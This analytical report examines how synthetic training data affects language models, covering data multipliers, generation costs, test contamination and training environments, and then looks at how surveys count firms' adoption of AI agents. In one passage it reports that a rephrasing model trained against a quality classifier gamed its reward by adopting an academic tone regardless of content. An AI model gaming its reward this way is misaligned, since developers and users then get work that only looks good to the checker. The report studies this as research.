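To isolate the effect of the data, the researchers trained three identical models with 600 million parameters, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational web documents. The Wikipedia and web models couldn't give valid answers to multiple-choice questions until they had extra training on conversations and sample questions. Even then, the SYNTH model led them by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones. It came within 0.7 points of Qwen3-0.6B on open-ended tasks, although Qwen3 had trained on about 230 times as many tokens.

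The SYNTH models know little beyond their source articles. The researchers asked a larger model in the series about 500 of the articles' subjects. It declined to answer for 20% of them, and 82% of its checkable claims were correct. When they asked about 600 subjects from other Wikipedia articles, it declined 67% of the time and its accuracy fell to 62%. OLMoE, which has a similar number of active parameters but was trained on web data, declined 7% of the time on those subjects, and 81% of its checkable claims were correct.

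The advantage over web data may also be smaller than it looks. The results come from the developers themselves, the models are small, and the two web-trained models did no better than chance on MMLU even after their extra training. The low token count leaves out the human text used to train the frontier model and the helpers, so the experiment doesn't show that developers can do without human text.

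*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models are trained repeatedly on synthetic data without any real samples. SYNTH does not contradict this, because it covers a single generation and nearly every factual answer in it is based on a passage that people wrote. If PleIAs used the finished models to write new source articles and repeated the process, the usual risk of collapse would return.

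### What separates gain from collapse

Synthetic data helps most when something besides the generating model determines its content. This is the original page in rephrasing, the checker in mathematics or programming, and a stronger model in distillation. Textbooks written from a few keywords have the least outside guidance and gave the weakest results. This outside guidance matters more than the proportion of synthetic data, although human text still has to cover the rare knowledge that models leave out. Variety also helps, and *Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that models become more fragile when their synthetic data comes from only a few sources.

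A company at the frontier can't learn from a stronger model, so it has to rely mainly on rephrasing and checking. Rephrasing could postpone the shortage of human text. If a mixture of two-thirds human text and one-third rephrased text needs only a fifth to a tenth as many tokens as human text alone, and the rephrased pages come from the same stock, that stock could support training that would otherwise need 7.5 to 15 times as much human text. With training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, this would delay the shortage by two to three years. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because the forecast already assumes filtered text, while the experiment compared the mixture with unfiltered text.

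Checking can add correct solutions that no person has written down, which rephrasing can't do. But it works best where answers are easy to verify, so synthetic data should speed up mathematics and programming more than open-ended work. Most benchmarks also consist of tasks with checkable answers, so scores may rise faster than a model's general usefulness. Developers can extend the method to essays or business plans by using a language model to grade them, but the grader may miss the same kinds of mistakes as the model that wrote them. In that case its approval adds little outside information, and repeated training on the approved answers could reinforce those mistakes.

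## Measuring the quality of synthetic data

No public index tracks the quality of synthetic data from year to year, the way the ECI tracks model capability. To build one, researchers would have to train the same model on each new dataset, compare it with a copy trained on a fixed collection of ordinary text, and account for the cost of making the data. They would also need test questions that the model that generated the data had never seen. Several teams have done parts of this, but with different models, baselines and tests, so their results don't form a trend.

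### The data multiplier

A natural unit for such an index is the data multiplier, which is how many tokens of ordinary text one token of a new dataset replaces:

data multiplier = ordinary tokens needed ÷ tokens needed with the new dataset, at equal model quality

To measure the quality of a synthetic dataset, researchers train a model on ordinary text and record its final score. They then train an identical model on the synthetic data, testing it at intervals to see when it reaches that score. The company DatologyAI did this in *BeyondWeb* (2025) with a model of 8 billion parameters, using average accuracy on 14 benchmarks as the score. The model needed 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection, but only 23.2 billion tokens of BeyondWeb, the company's rephrased data. DatologyAI reports this as a multiplier of 7.7. The multiplier was only 2.7 when the baseline was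 Nvidia's rephrased dataset, Nemotron-Synth, because the model needed 66.2 billion tokens of BeyondWeb to match the accuracy reached with 180 billion tokens of Nemotron-Synth.

DatologyAI sells data curation, so it benefits from a high figure. It says it chose RedPajama because the collection's light filtering makes the effect of synthetic data easier to see, which is a fair reason. But it made BeyondWeb from a high-quality part of DCLM, a more carefully filtered web collection, so the 7.7 figure includes the benefit of starting from better pages.

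A multiplier can also apply to human text instead of training tokens. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, gave a model of 300 million parameters only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited training compute. Adding 32 rewrites of every page lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41. By their scaling law, the model would have needed 1.48 times as much web text to reach that loss without the rewrites. More rewrites would probably not have helped much. Joining all the rewrites of a page into one long document raised the multiplier to 1.64, and inserting generated explanations between the parts of the original page raised it to 1.80.

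*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) reports a two- to threefold improvement in data efficiency, which here means how far rewriting can stretch a stock of good text. Yu and Xiong used reinforcement learning to train a small model to rewrite web pages, rewarding it for quality and for staying close to the original. A filter had kept 7.2 billion tokens of good text from a pool of 72 billion. Results were best when rewritten text doubled that amount, about as good when it tripled it, and worse when it quadrupled it.

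| Source | Figure | What it counts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondWeb | 7.7 | Training tokens, at equal benchmark accuracy | RedPajama |
| BeyondWeb | 2.7 | Training tokens, at equal benchmark accuracy | Nemotron-Synth |
| Kang and colleagues | 5–10 | Training tokens, at equal loss | Unfiltered Common Crawl |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.48–1.80 | Human text, at equal loss | DCLM text, repeated |
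| Yu and Xiong | 2–3 | Stock of usable text | Filtered DCLM text |

Synthetic data lets developers do more with the same compute if it reduces the total number of tokens needed for training, but if it only replaces human text, it just postpones the shortage of that text. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency already include savings in training tokens, so a forecaster who multiplies those estimates by a separate gain from synthetic data counts the savings twice.

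Yu and Xiong's results also show how a multiplier can become meaningless. Their model of 2.8 billion parameters scored 36.7 after training on 55.9 billion tokens that included rewritten text. With filtered web text alone, it scored 35.4 after the same number of tokens and 35.6 after 84.7 billion. The multiplier must therefore be above 84.7 / 55.9, or about 1.5, but how far above is unknown. The model trained only on web text was repeating the same 14.4 billion tokens and had almost stopped improving. If it never reached 36.7, the multiplier would be infinite, even though the scores differ by about one point.

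The multiplier can also change with the size of the training set. In the theory of Wang and colleagues, a model learns rare facts only from real examples. Once it has learned the common facts, a dataset that is one-third synthetic would therefore need 1.5 times as many tokens as real data alone, a multiplier of 0.67. The theory is pessimistic because it leaves out any benefit from clearer writing, but it is a reason to measure the multiplier at several sizes.

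### What the data costs to make

A high data multiplier doesn't save compute overall if generating the synthetic data takes as much compute as it saves in training. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters needs 10¹² ordinary tokens. By the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens, training takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. If half as many tokens are enough when a third of them are synthetic, the data multiplier is 2 and training takes 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, but someone has to generate about 1.67 × 10¹¹ synthetic tokens first.

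Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter of the generator. A generator with 8 billion parameters therefore uses 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which brings the total to 2.67 × 10²² and the net gain to 1.8. A generator with 70 billion parameters uses 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, almost as much as the training run, and leaves a net gain of 1.01. In general,

net gain = m / (1 + s × G / (3 × N × r))

where m is the data multiplier, s the synthetic share, G and N the parameters of the generator and the new model, and r the number of training runs that use the data. A generator that rephrases text also has to read it. If the source is as long as the rewrite, this doubles the cost of generation.

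| Generator | Net gain, writing only | With reading | With reading, data used in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1.97 | 1.95 | 1.99 |
| 8 billion | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.96 |
| 70 billion | 1.01 | 0.68 | 1.67 |

Small generators seem to be good enough for rephrasing. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared generators with 270 million to 27 billion parameters from one family and found no consistent benefit beyond 1 billion. DatologyAI saw little improvement beyond 3 billion. Small generators also need much less compute. Rephrasing 72 billion tokens took 727 hours on an H100 chip with one of Yu and Xiong's small models, including the time to train it, compared with 63,360 hours for an earlier method that used a 70-billion-parameter model. Complicated instructions may still need a larger generator. When the prompt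 asked the generator to plan before rewriting, Niklaus and colleagues got better data from a 4-billion-parameter model than from a 1-billion-parameter one.

The net gain is smaller when a checker rejects most of the output. If only one in ten solutions passes, the generator has to write ten times as much for every token the developer keeps. In the example with an 8-billion-parameter generator, the gain falls from 1.8 to 0.95. A developer would generate such data only if it taught the model something that more ordinary text could not, or if many later models could use it.

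Kim and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme method by assuming unlimited compute. Their 32 rewrites contain about 18 tokens for every token of the original. Generating them with an 8-billion-parameter model takes over 100 times as much compute as one pass of the small model through the web text. That could be worthwhile when human text has run out, but not when compute is the limit.

Yu and Xiong tested whether the compute used to rewrite text would have been better used for training. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on four times as many tokens of ordinary text, enough to match the total compute of their method. It scored 27.9, compared with 29.7 for the model trained with rewritten text. However, the longer run included lower-quality pages, and a shorter run on only the best pages scored 28.6 with less compute. The advantage of rewriting is smaller when compared with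 that shorter run.

### One test for many datasets

The comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Hugging Face, is the closest thing to a common standard. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged each model's results on 12 benchmarks. Because every model was trained on the same number of tokens, the comparison ranks datasets but doesn't give a multiplier.

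DCLM, which contains no synthetic text, scored 13.8, and the best existing synthetic datasets scored 13.5. Only one of eight established rephrasing prompts clearly beat DCLM. It turned pages into varied questions and answers and scored 14.6. Two of the eight came from *BeyondWeb*, but DatologyAI had used those as simple comparisons, so this wasn't a test of its full method. The researchers' own prompts did better, scoring from 14.3 to 15.3 by rewriting pages as tutorials, lists of common questions, tables or mathematics problems. Practice with the format may explain part of the lead, because the benchmarks include school mathematics and questions about tables.

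SYNTH, the dataset made from Wikipedia articles, scored 10.0 and beat only a collection of deliberately low-quality web pages. Yet in its developers' experiment, it had led Wikipedia and educational documents by 11 to 17 points. *It's All Training* reports that an automated judge also rated it above other open datasets for quality and educational value. The two experiments used different baselines, tests and training lengths, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. An index would have to choose one set of these, and this case suggests that its ranking could depend heavily on the choice.

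The format of test questions can also obscure what a model learns from a dataset. When SYNTH's developers removed its reasoning but kept the questions and answers, multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 42.2% to 41.8%, while accuracy on open-ended tasks fell from 24.3% to 22.0%. Someone using only the multiple-choice test would have concluded that the reasoning had close to zero value.

### Scores that avoid a training run

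Training a model on every candidate dataset is expensive, so researchers look for properties of the text that predict the result. One is diversity, because repetitive data leaves a model with less to learn. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between a diversity score and accuracy on school mathematics across seven synthetic datasets. A score for resemblance to real problems had no significant correlation with accuracy. But all seven datasets came from the same process and differed in how many real problems the researchers had used as seeds. The result therefore shows that diversity can rank datasets made by one process, which is easier than comparing unrelated datasets.

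The link between diversity and model performance is weaker elsewhere. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) examines chest X-rays and finds only a limited correlation between accuracy and several diversity scores, although some other scores correlated better. A clinical expert considered the scanner the main source of diversity, but when images from another scanner were added, the model learned a shortcut, relying on a cue that happened to go with the right answer. Kang and colleagues similarly found that raw web text covered more distinct words than synthetic text but didn't produce better models.

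Developers can also raise a diversity score by damaging the data. *SynAE* (2026) describes a method for making test tasks for agents by blanking out words in real tasks and having a model fill them in. Blanking out more words made the tasks more diverse but less like the originals.

Another approach is to grade each example and keep the best. A grader's overall accuracy gives a poor idea of how clean the resulting data will be. If a model solves a share p of problems and the checker accepts every correct solution but also a share f of the wrong ones, then

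share of accepted solutions that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If a checker accepts all correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, a model that solves half the problems gets a training set that is 95% correct. If the model solves one problem in ten, only 69% of the accepted solutions are correct, and if it solves one in a hundred, only 17% are. The checker is therefore least useful on problems the model can rarely solve, which is where new training data would be most valuable.

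A generator trained to get high scores from a grader may also learn to exploit it. When Yu and Xiong used a simple quality classifier as the reward, their rephraser learned to write in an academic tone, which scored well whatever the content. DataMan, a language model that marks text on criteria such as coherence and accuracy, worked better, but only when combined with the rewards for staying close to the original. With DataMan alone, the quality marks rose quickly, but the rewrites drifted from their sources and most of the benefit to the new model disappeared. DataMan was also worse than the simple classifier at choosing which ordinary web pages to train on, so a good filter may not make a good reward.

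*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make it produce examples of unwanted behaviour, such as flattery, and then trained detectors on them. Datasets in which a higher share of examples showed the intended behaviour tended to produce worse detectors. Adding a diversity score made the quality measure a better predictor of the detectors' performance, but the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.49.

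Wang and colleagues propose a way to estimate a dataset's value without repeated training. It uses the model's errors on the dataset, the dataset's distance from the test data and two other terms. The estimates matched the measured value of data more closely than those of earlier methods, but they still depend on which test data the researcher chooses.

### When the test gets into the data

A test can overstate quality if its questions, or close variants of them, end up in the training set. Synthetic data makes this harder to detect because a generator that memorized a benchmark may write the same problems with new names and numbers, and a search for exact copies won't find them. A model trained on this data then seems to learn faster from synthetic text, which inflates the data multiplier.

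When DatologyAI used a model to generate continuations of web text, it gave the model only the second half of each paragraph. This was because a generator that had already been trained on a page could reproduce the real continuation, which would put human text in the synthetic data. Models trained on the continuations scored 46.2%, compared with 45.5% when the real text was repeated instead and 46.2% with twice as much real text. DatologyAI warns that the generator had still been trained on far more than the 20 billion tokens in the experiment, so it may have added knowledge from outside them.

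Kim and colleagues chose all their training settings by the loss on ordinary web pages and looked at benchmarks only afterwards. This stops researchers from tuning their method to the benchmarks, but a generator could still reproduce benchmark questions memorized in training. Using questions written after the generator's training ended would help, but researchers would have to keep replacing the test. A yearly index would then need some overlap between old and new tests, as the ECI has.

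### The quality of training environments

In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of a dataset is an environment, which consists of tasks, the tools a model may use and a program that scores the result. The number of environments is a poor measure of their value, because the value depends on the model being trained. When Yu and Xiong trained their rephraser, the model made eight attempts at each task, and the training program compared each reward with the average of the eight. If all eight attempts earned the same reward, the model learned nothing from the task.

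For a task with only success or failure, the chance of a useful group is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

where p is the model's success rate. This is 99% at p = 0.5 but only 8% at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. An environment that teaches one model a great deal may therefore be too hard for a weaker one and worn out for its successor. To describe its quality, a developer would have to report how often a particular model succeeds, how often the scoring program accepts a bad result, and how much the training improves performance on other tasks.

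In *SynAE*, artificial tasks that led agents to use tools in unrealistic patterns still ranked strong and weak models in nearly the right order. Checking that better models score higher, a common test of an environment, therefore doesn't establish that the environment resembles the work it is supposed to prepare a model for.

### What developers disclose

Companies readily say they use synthetic data. According to DatologyAI, the developers of models including Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 report substantial use of rephrased text or gains from it. Nvidia's researchers rephrased two trillion tokens for one of their datasets. But *It's All Training* notes that many frontier companies have built their own synthetic datasets, none of which are public.

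Open research groups disclose much more. Niklaus and colleagues published their prompts, software and a dataset of 486 billion tokens. Outsiders can check such work, though it involves models far smaller than those at the frontier. Some projects release too little for a full comparison. The 70-billion-parameter rephrasing method came with data but no code, so Yu and Xiong had to compare their own method with a sample made from different web pages. They reran the rephrasing method on the same pages as theirs, but only with a smaller generator.

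Even if every company published its total number of synthetic tokens, the totals would be weak evidence of quality, since a company can generate more text without generating better text. The multiplier against a fixed baseline, measured at several model sizes and reported with the generator's size and compute, would be much better evidence. Companies have commercial reasons to withhold these figures, and those with something to sell have reasons to publish only the favorable results. A vendor is therefore almost as likely to report a new record if progress is steady as if it is speeding up.

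### Readings that would change the expected pace

Patel and Han report a 12-fold gain from better public datasets between 2019 and 2025, or about 1.5 times a year, without synthetic data. Synthetic data would raise the expected pace only if its gains, minus the cost of generating it, increased that rate.

These gains would also have to persist in large models. Yu and Xiong's rewritten text improved scores by 14.5% in a 400-million-parameter model, but by only 3.7% in one with 2.8 billion parameters. The larger model's gain rose to 4.7% with longer training, so the decline may partly reflect how long each model trained. DatologyAI found no steady decline between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. If the multiplier fell towards one in still larger models, the expected pace would be lower, because frontier models would gain little from methods that work well in small experiments.

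The most informative test would be whether a model can improve by training on its own checked output, without a stronger teacher. Results on rephrasing are mildly encouraging. If the benefit came mainly from the teacher's knowledge, larger generators should produce better data, but Niklaus and colleagues found that they mostly don't. Yu and Xiong improved a 2.8-billion-parameter model using a rephraser with about 1 billion parameters. But that rephraser had trained on much more text than the model it improved, so it was smaller but not less knowledgeable. Kim and colleagues expect their gains to carry over to a model that rewrites its own training data, but they used a much larger generator because training a capable one from scratch would have cost too much.

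A single success would not show that the process can continue. A developer could test this by training a model on its own checked output, letting the improved model generate the next batch, and measuring the multiplier in every round. A multiplier of 1.5 in each of three rounds would compound to 3.4, while one that fell from 1.5 to 1.1 and then to 1.0 would level off at a total of 1.65. Only a steady multiplier would support a forecast of accelerating progress. The plateau after 32 rewrites per page makes a falling multiplier more likely for simple rephrasing. Checked solutions might do better because the checker adds information that the model lacks.

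Tasks that are hard to check matter just as much for a transformation of the whole economy, but the evidence on them is thin and not very hopeful. Yu and Xiong's rewriting raised the share of text with top marks for overall quality from 20% to 60%, but even then few texts got top marks for creativity or new knowledge, as one would expect from a method that rewards staying close to the original. The evidence would be more convincing if a model trained on checked mathematics and programming then wrote better business plans or research proposals, as judged by experts who didn't know which model had written them.

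## How the adoption of AI agents is counted

Better training methods change the economy only once firms use the resulting models, so forecasters also track how many firms use AI agents. Published figures for 2026 range from 15% to 89%, mostly because researchers surveyed different groups and defined use differently. A change in the sample or the definition can therefore be mistaken for a change in the economy.

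### Five surveys of firms

The broadest American figure comes from the Census Bureau, which asks a representative sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. According to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% had done so in the survey round that ended on 3 May. The question covers every kind of AI, so the share of firms using agents is presumably lower.

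Consulting firms ask about agents directly, but mostly at large companies. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents at organizations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%. News Anyway reports that Deloitte surveyed 501 senior leaders at US companies and found that 15% had scaled deployments in which several agents work together. KPMG reported in September that 62% of American organizations were "building, testing, or deploying" agents. In November, the business research publisher PYMNTS reported that 89% of large US companies used agentic AI.

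The investor Nathan Benaich (2026) compares several such figures in *AI adoption in 2026* and warns that percentages from different populations can't be averaged into one adoption rate.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | Round ending 3 May 2026 | Representative sample of US firms of all sizes | Any AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8% of firms |
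| McKinsey (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 4 May to 8 June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of them at organizations with revenue above $1 billion | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% of respondents at those large organizations, 22% at smaller ones |
| Deloitte (in News Anyway) | April to June 2026 | 501 senior leaders at US companies in five industries | Scaled deployment of several coordinated agents | 15% of companies |
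| KPMG | Third quarter of 2026 | US executives | "Building, testing, or deploying" agents | 62% of organizations |
| PYMNTS | November 2026 | Large US companies | Using agentic AI | 89% of companies |

McKinsey, Deloitte and KPMG all sell advice on adopting AI, which gives them an interest in the subject but not a consistent reason to report high or low figures. A client may fear falling behind after reading that 62% of companies are working on agents, or may conclude that the job needs expert help after reading that only 15% have scaled them.

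Deloitte's 15% also seems to be a share of only the companies that had already started with agents. Another 42% of respondents were testing small numbers of agents, and 43% were expanding them across the company. These three groups add up to 100%, so none of the respondents were companies without agents. The share of all companies would therefore be lower.

### What counts as an agent

Executives differ in what they call an agent. In the PYMNTS survey, 78% would limit agents to reading company directories, and only 20% would let them complete tasks, with approval or on their own. An agent that can only look things up is close to a search tool. If only systems that carry out tasks over many steps count as agents, the true adoption rate may be nearer to 20% than to 89%, although the question was about what executives would allow, not what their agents were doing.

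The line between a pilot and real use matters just as much. CIO Dive reported KPMG's results for mid-2025, when about a third of organizations had fully deployed agents, 57% were piloting them and 10% were exploring the idea. Adoption was therefore about 33% counting only full deployment, or about 90% counting pilots too. KPMG's 62% for 2026 is hard to interpret because the same KPMG page describes it both as deployment and as "building, testing, or deploying". If it included tests, the share would have fallen from about 90% in a year when every other survey shows growth or no change. More likely, the question was still about deployment and the wider description is careless.

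McKinsey's standard of "scaling in one or more functions" is also easy to meet, since one department is enough. A bank that uses agents only on its IT help desk counts the same as a bank that has reorganized all its work around them. McKinsey's respondents most often report scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering.

KPMG's worldwide survey can give three different adoption figures, depending on what is counted. *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (KPMG, 2026) reports that 32% of companies are deploying and scaling agents and a further 27% are coordinating several of them, or 59% in total. But it identifies only about 11% of organizations as pulling ahead of the rest, because they have built AI into the way the business runs.

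### Counting firms or counting people

Surveys of the same country at the same time can also produce different adoption rates because some count firms and others count workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three such surveys for the Federal Reserve. At the end of 2025, about 18% of firms used AI, and 41% of workers used generative AI at work. About 54% of workers had an employer that used language models, and 78% had one that used some kind of AI.

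Part of the gap comes from the size of firms. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ 56% of the workforce. Large firms are also more likely to use AI. Suppose that 18% of firms with fewer than 250 employees used it and 37% of the larger ones did. The rate for all firms would be

0.991 × 18% + 0.009 × 37% ≈ 18%

but the share of employees whose firm used AI would be

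0.44 × 18% + 0.56 × 37% ≈ 29%

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Census Bureau researchers, applies this calculation to actual responses from the bureau's survey, which raises the rate from 18% to 32%.

Allen thinks differences in samples and in the unit counted probably explain most of the spread. But 32% and 78% are both estimates of the share of employees whose firm uses AI, and they are still far apart. Weighting by employment closes only about a quarter of the original 60-point gap, so most of the gap must have other causes.

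One possible explanation for the difference is who answers each survey. The 78% comes from a survey of senior executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Executives may know more about their firm's software than whoever answers the Census Bureau, but they may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain the difference, because the Census rate would stay below 30% even if it included every firm whose respondent didn't know whether it used AI (about 10% to 11% of respondents). Allen also suggests that Census respondents may still think the question is about substantial use, because the Bureau originally worded it that way.

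Workers and firms don't always adopt AI together. In the Census study, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some employees had started using AI without a formal decision by their firm, and other firms had adopted AI that workers didn't use in their own tasks.

These rates also don't show how much people use AI. While 41% of workers used generative AI at work, only 12% used it daily. Among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions.

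### The question that changed

The Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". Under the old wording, a firm that used AI to write advertisements or sort its invoices could reasonably answer no. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, published by the spending platform Ramp, also points out that "goods and services" is vague for a software company. Ramp publishes a rival index with higher figures, but the Bureau gave much the same reasons for the change.

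The think tank EIG puts the adoption rate at 10% in September under the old wording and 17.3% in November under the new one. Joining the two figures into one series would suggest that adoption grew 73% in two months. Allen calculates that it grew 68% in a year under the old wording. At that pace, the September rate would have reached about 10.9% by November, so the new wording accounted for roughly 6.4 of the 7.3 percentage points of increase.

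Multiplying all the older figures by 17.3 / 10.9, or about 1.6, would not repair the series, because the effect of the new wording varied by industry. The reported rate jumped by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. A law firm sells documents, so a lawyer who drafted them with AI could answer yes under either wording, but a factory that used AI only in its office could answer yes only under the new one. Asking a random half of the firms the old question and the other half the new one would measure the effect directly.

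The series has been consistent since November, and the rate stayed between 17% and 20% from December to May. It rose among firms with at least 20 employees and didn't change significantly among smaller ones. About 20,000 firms answered each round in late 2025, so chance alone should move the national figure by only about half a percentage point. The answers may still be unrepresentative, because the Bureau contacts about 200,000 firms at a time and roughly nine in ten don't reply.

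The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to, and by the end of June about 9% were using it. Under the new wording, slightly more than 20% expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, and 19.8% were using it in May. With only two comparisons, it is too early to rely on these expectations, but the share of firms expecting to use AI was between 20% and 23% from December to May, which suggests slow growth rather than a sudden rise.

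### KPMG's quarterly figures

The figures in KPMG's quarterly survey have moved in ways that the adoption of agents probably didn't, although a quarterly series should be well suited to showing a change of pace. KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) put the share of companies with at least some agents at 42%, and *AI at Scale* (2026) put it at 26% one quarter later. *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026) then put it at 54%. *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) gives 53% for the following quarter and restates the earlier 54% as 55%.

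| Quarter | Share of organizations | KPMG's description |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 11% | Deployed agents |
| Q2 2025 | 33% | Deployed agents |
| Q3 2025 | 42% | Deployed at least some agents |
| Q4 2025 | 26% | Agent deployment |
| Q1 2026 | 54% or 55% | Actively deploying agents |
| Q2 2026 | 53% | Using agents |
| Q3 2026 | 62% | Building, testing or deploying agents |

KPMG attributed the fall at the end of 2025 partly to leaders adopting stricter ideas of what a true agent is. If so, a company could have changed its answer from yes to no while keeping all its agents. But a stricter definition makes the doubling in the next quarter harder to explain, unless leaders then relaxed it or agents spread extraordinarily fast.

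Small samples add noise. For a random sample of n companies with a share p, the usual margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The fourth-quarter survey had 130 respondents, so its margin of error was about 7.5 points. The next two surveys had 237 and 204. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a jump from 26% to 54%, but it could produce the latest rise, from 53% to 62%, if KPMG again surveyed roughly 200 people.

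KPMG's industry results are just as unstable. In the first quarter of 2026, 39% of asset managers and private equity firms were "scaling, deploying, and orchestrating" agents. In the second, 19% were deploying them. In the June release, 18% of companies in the main survey coordinated several agents. The September page reports 25%, but lists 6% for both previous quarters, which contradicts the June release. These figures are too inconsistent to use for estimating a growth rate.

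### A fall from 75% to 56% in one month

In July 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked readers whether their companies let AI agents change live software based on automated tests, without human review. Among companies with autonomous agents, 75% allowed this for some changes or were preparing to allow it within a year. In August the share was 56% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

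The change in the mix of respondents should have pushed the result up. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 44% of the July sample and 53% of the August one, and in July 88% of them were in favour, compared with roughly 65% of everyone else. If opinions had stayed the same, the August mix would have given about 77%. But the share of these decision-makers in favour fell to 61% in August.

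The two surveys reached separate, self-selected groups of readers, so they are not enough to support VentureBeat's conclusion that the surveyed organizations really became more cautious. In August, about 118 of the 140 respondents worked at companies with autonomous agents. A drop of 19 points between two random samples of that size would be very unlikely to occur by chance, but the usual calculation doesn't apply to people who choose whether to take part.

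In the same surveys, the share of respondents using OpenAI's tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59% over the same month. Companies seldom adopt new tools that fast, so the August respondents probably came from different kinds of companies, in addition to having different job titles. This difference could also explain some of the fall in trust.

The headline figure also combines companies' plans with their current practice. In August, 32% of companies with agents already allowed some unreviewed changes and 24% were working towards it. Executives can change their plans in a month, but they usually need a reason and some effort to shut down a working system. Measuring how much opinion changed requires asking the same people twice. The Census Bureau comes close to this by sending each firm in its sample four or five questionnaires a year.

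### What firms pay for

Payment records avoid the problems of wording and memory. Ramp's index, which draws on more than 85,000 American businesses, measures the share of its customers that paid for any AI product in a given month. The share was 56.8% in October 2026, up one percentage point from the previous month (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). As Benaich notes, the index misses free tools and anything a firm buys outside Ramp, and it counts subscriptions that nobody uses.

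Ramp's customers aren't typical of American firms, but its figures are sometimes presented as shares of all U.S. businesses. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, describes the September figure as "more than half of all businesses". Ramp's own newsletter does the same in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, which puts the share of "U.S. businesses" paying Anthropic at 43.8%. That is more than twice the share of firms that told the Census Bureau in May that they used any AI, free or paid.

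Ramp also has a product to sell, and news of large or wasteful AI bills is good advertising for it. The product, launched in July, tracks AI bills, and Ramp claims it can cut monthly spending by 12% (Bacudo, 2026, *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams*).

The adoption rate counts a firm with a small subscription the same as a firm running a thousand agents, so it misses large differences in spending. According to Kharazian's figures, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee in October, while the median firm within the top 1% spent $10,200, about 625 times as much. The top 1% accounts for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of the firms in it are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. A hundred ordinary firms could buy their first subscription without visibly changing total spending.

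Spending by department is a closer measure of agent adoption. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and customer support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Companies use agents in both departments, but Ramp can't tell from a payment whether a support team bought an agent that resolves complaints or a chatbot that answers simple questions.

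Monthly spending figures can be revised and can fluctuate widely. Ramp first put July AI spending among the top 1% of firms at about $7,400 per employee, then raised the figure to about $8,000 because some transactions had arrived late. It then reported a 9.7% fall in August as one of several weaknesses in the case for AI spending, while noting that many engineers take holidays that month. The October figure was about 42% above August's. The group contains few firms, so neither the fall nor the rise is strong evidence of a trend.

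### Revenue and tokens

AI developers' revenue covers customers who are missing from Ramp's data. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), a market commentary, reports from those accounts that $13.1 billion of the company's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use, for which customers pay by the token. Metered revenue reflects use better than subscription revenue, which stays the same however much a customer uses the product. But it doesn't separate agents from ordinary chatbot questions, and it also changes with prices.

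Spending on tokens is the number of tokens multiplied by the average price. In October, AI spending on Ramp rose by 1.65% and the average price per token fell by 21%. If both figures describe the same purchases, the number of tokens grew by

1.0165 / 0.79 − 1 ≈ 29%

One month's data therefore show almost no growth in dollars but very fast growth in tokens. Dollars are the better guide to whether AI companies can pay for more computing power, while tokens more closely measure how much work firms give to AI, but only if the amount of work per token stays the same.

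The number of tokens an agent uses often doesn't reflect how much work it completes. An agent that needs five attempts of 200,000 tokens to finish a job uses a million tokens, while a better agent that succeeds on the first attempt uses 200,000. Progress can therefore reduce the count, and a badly designed agent can raise it by repeating the same steps. IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* attributes some unexpectedly high bills to such loops. Ramp has a rule against using the most expensive models for certain tasks that run overnight on a loop.

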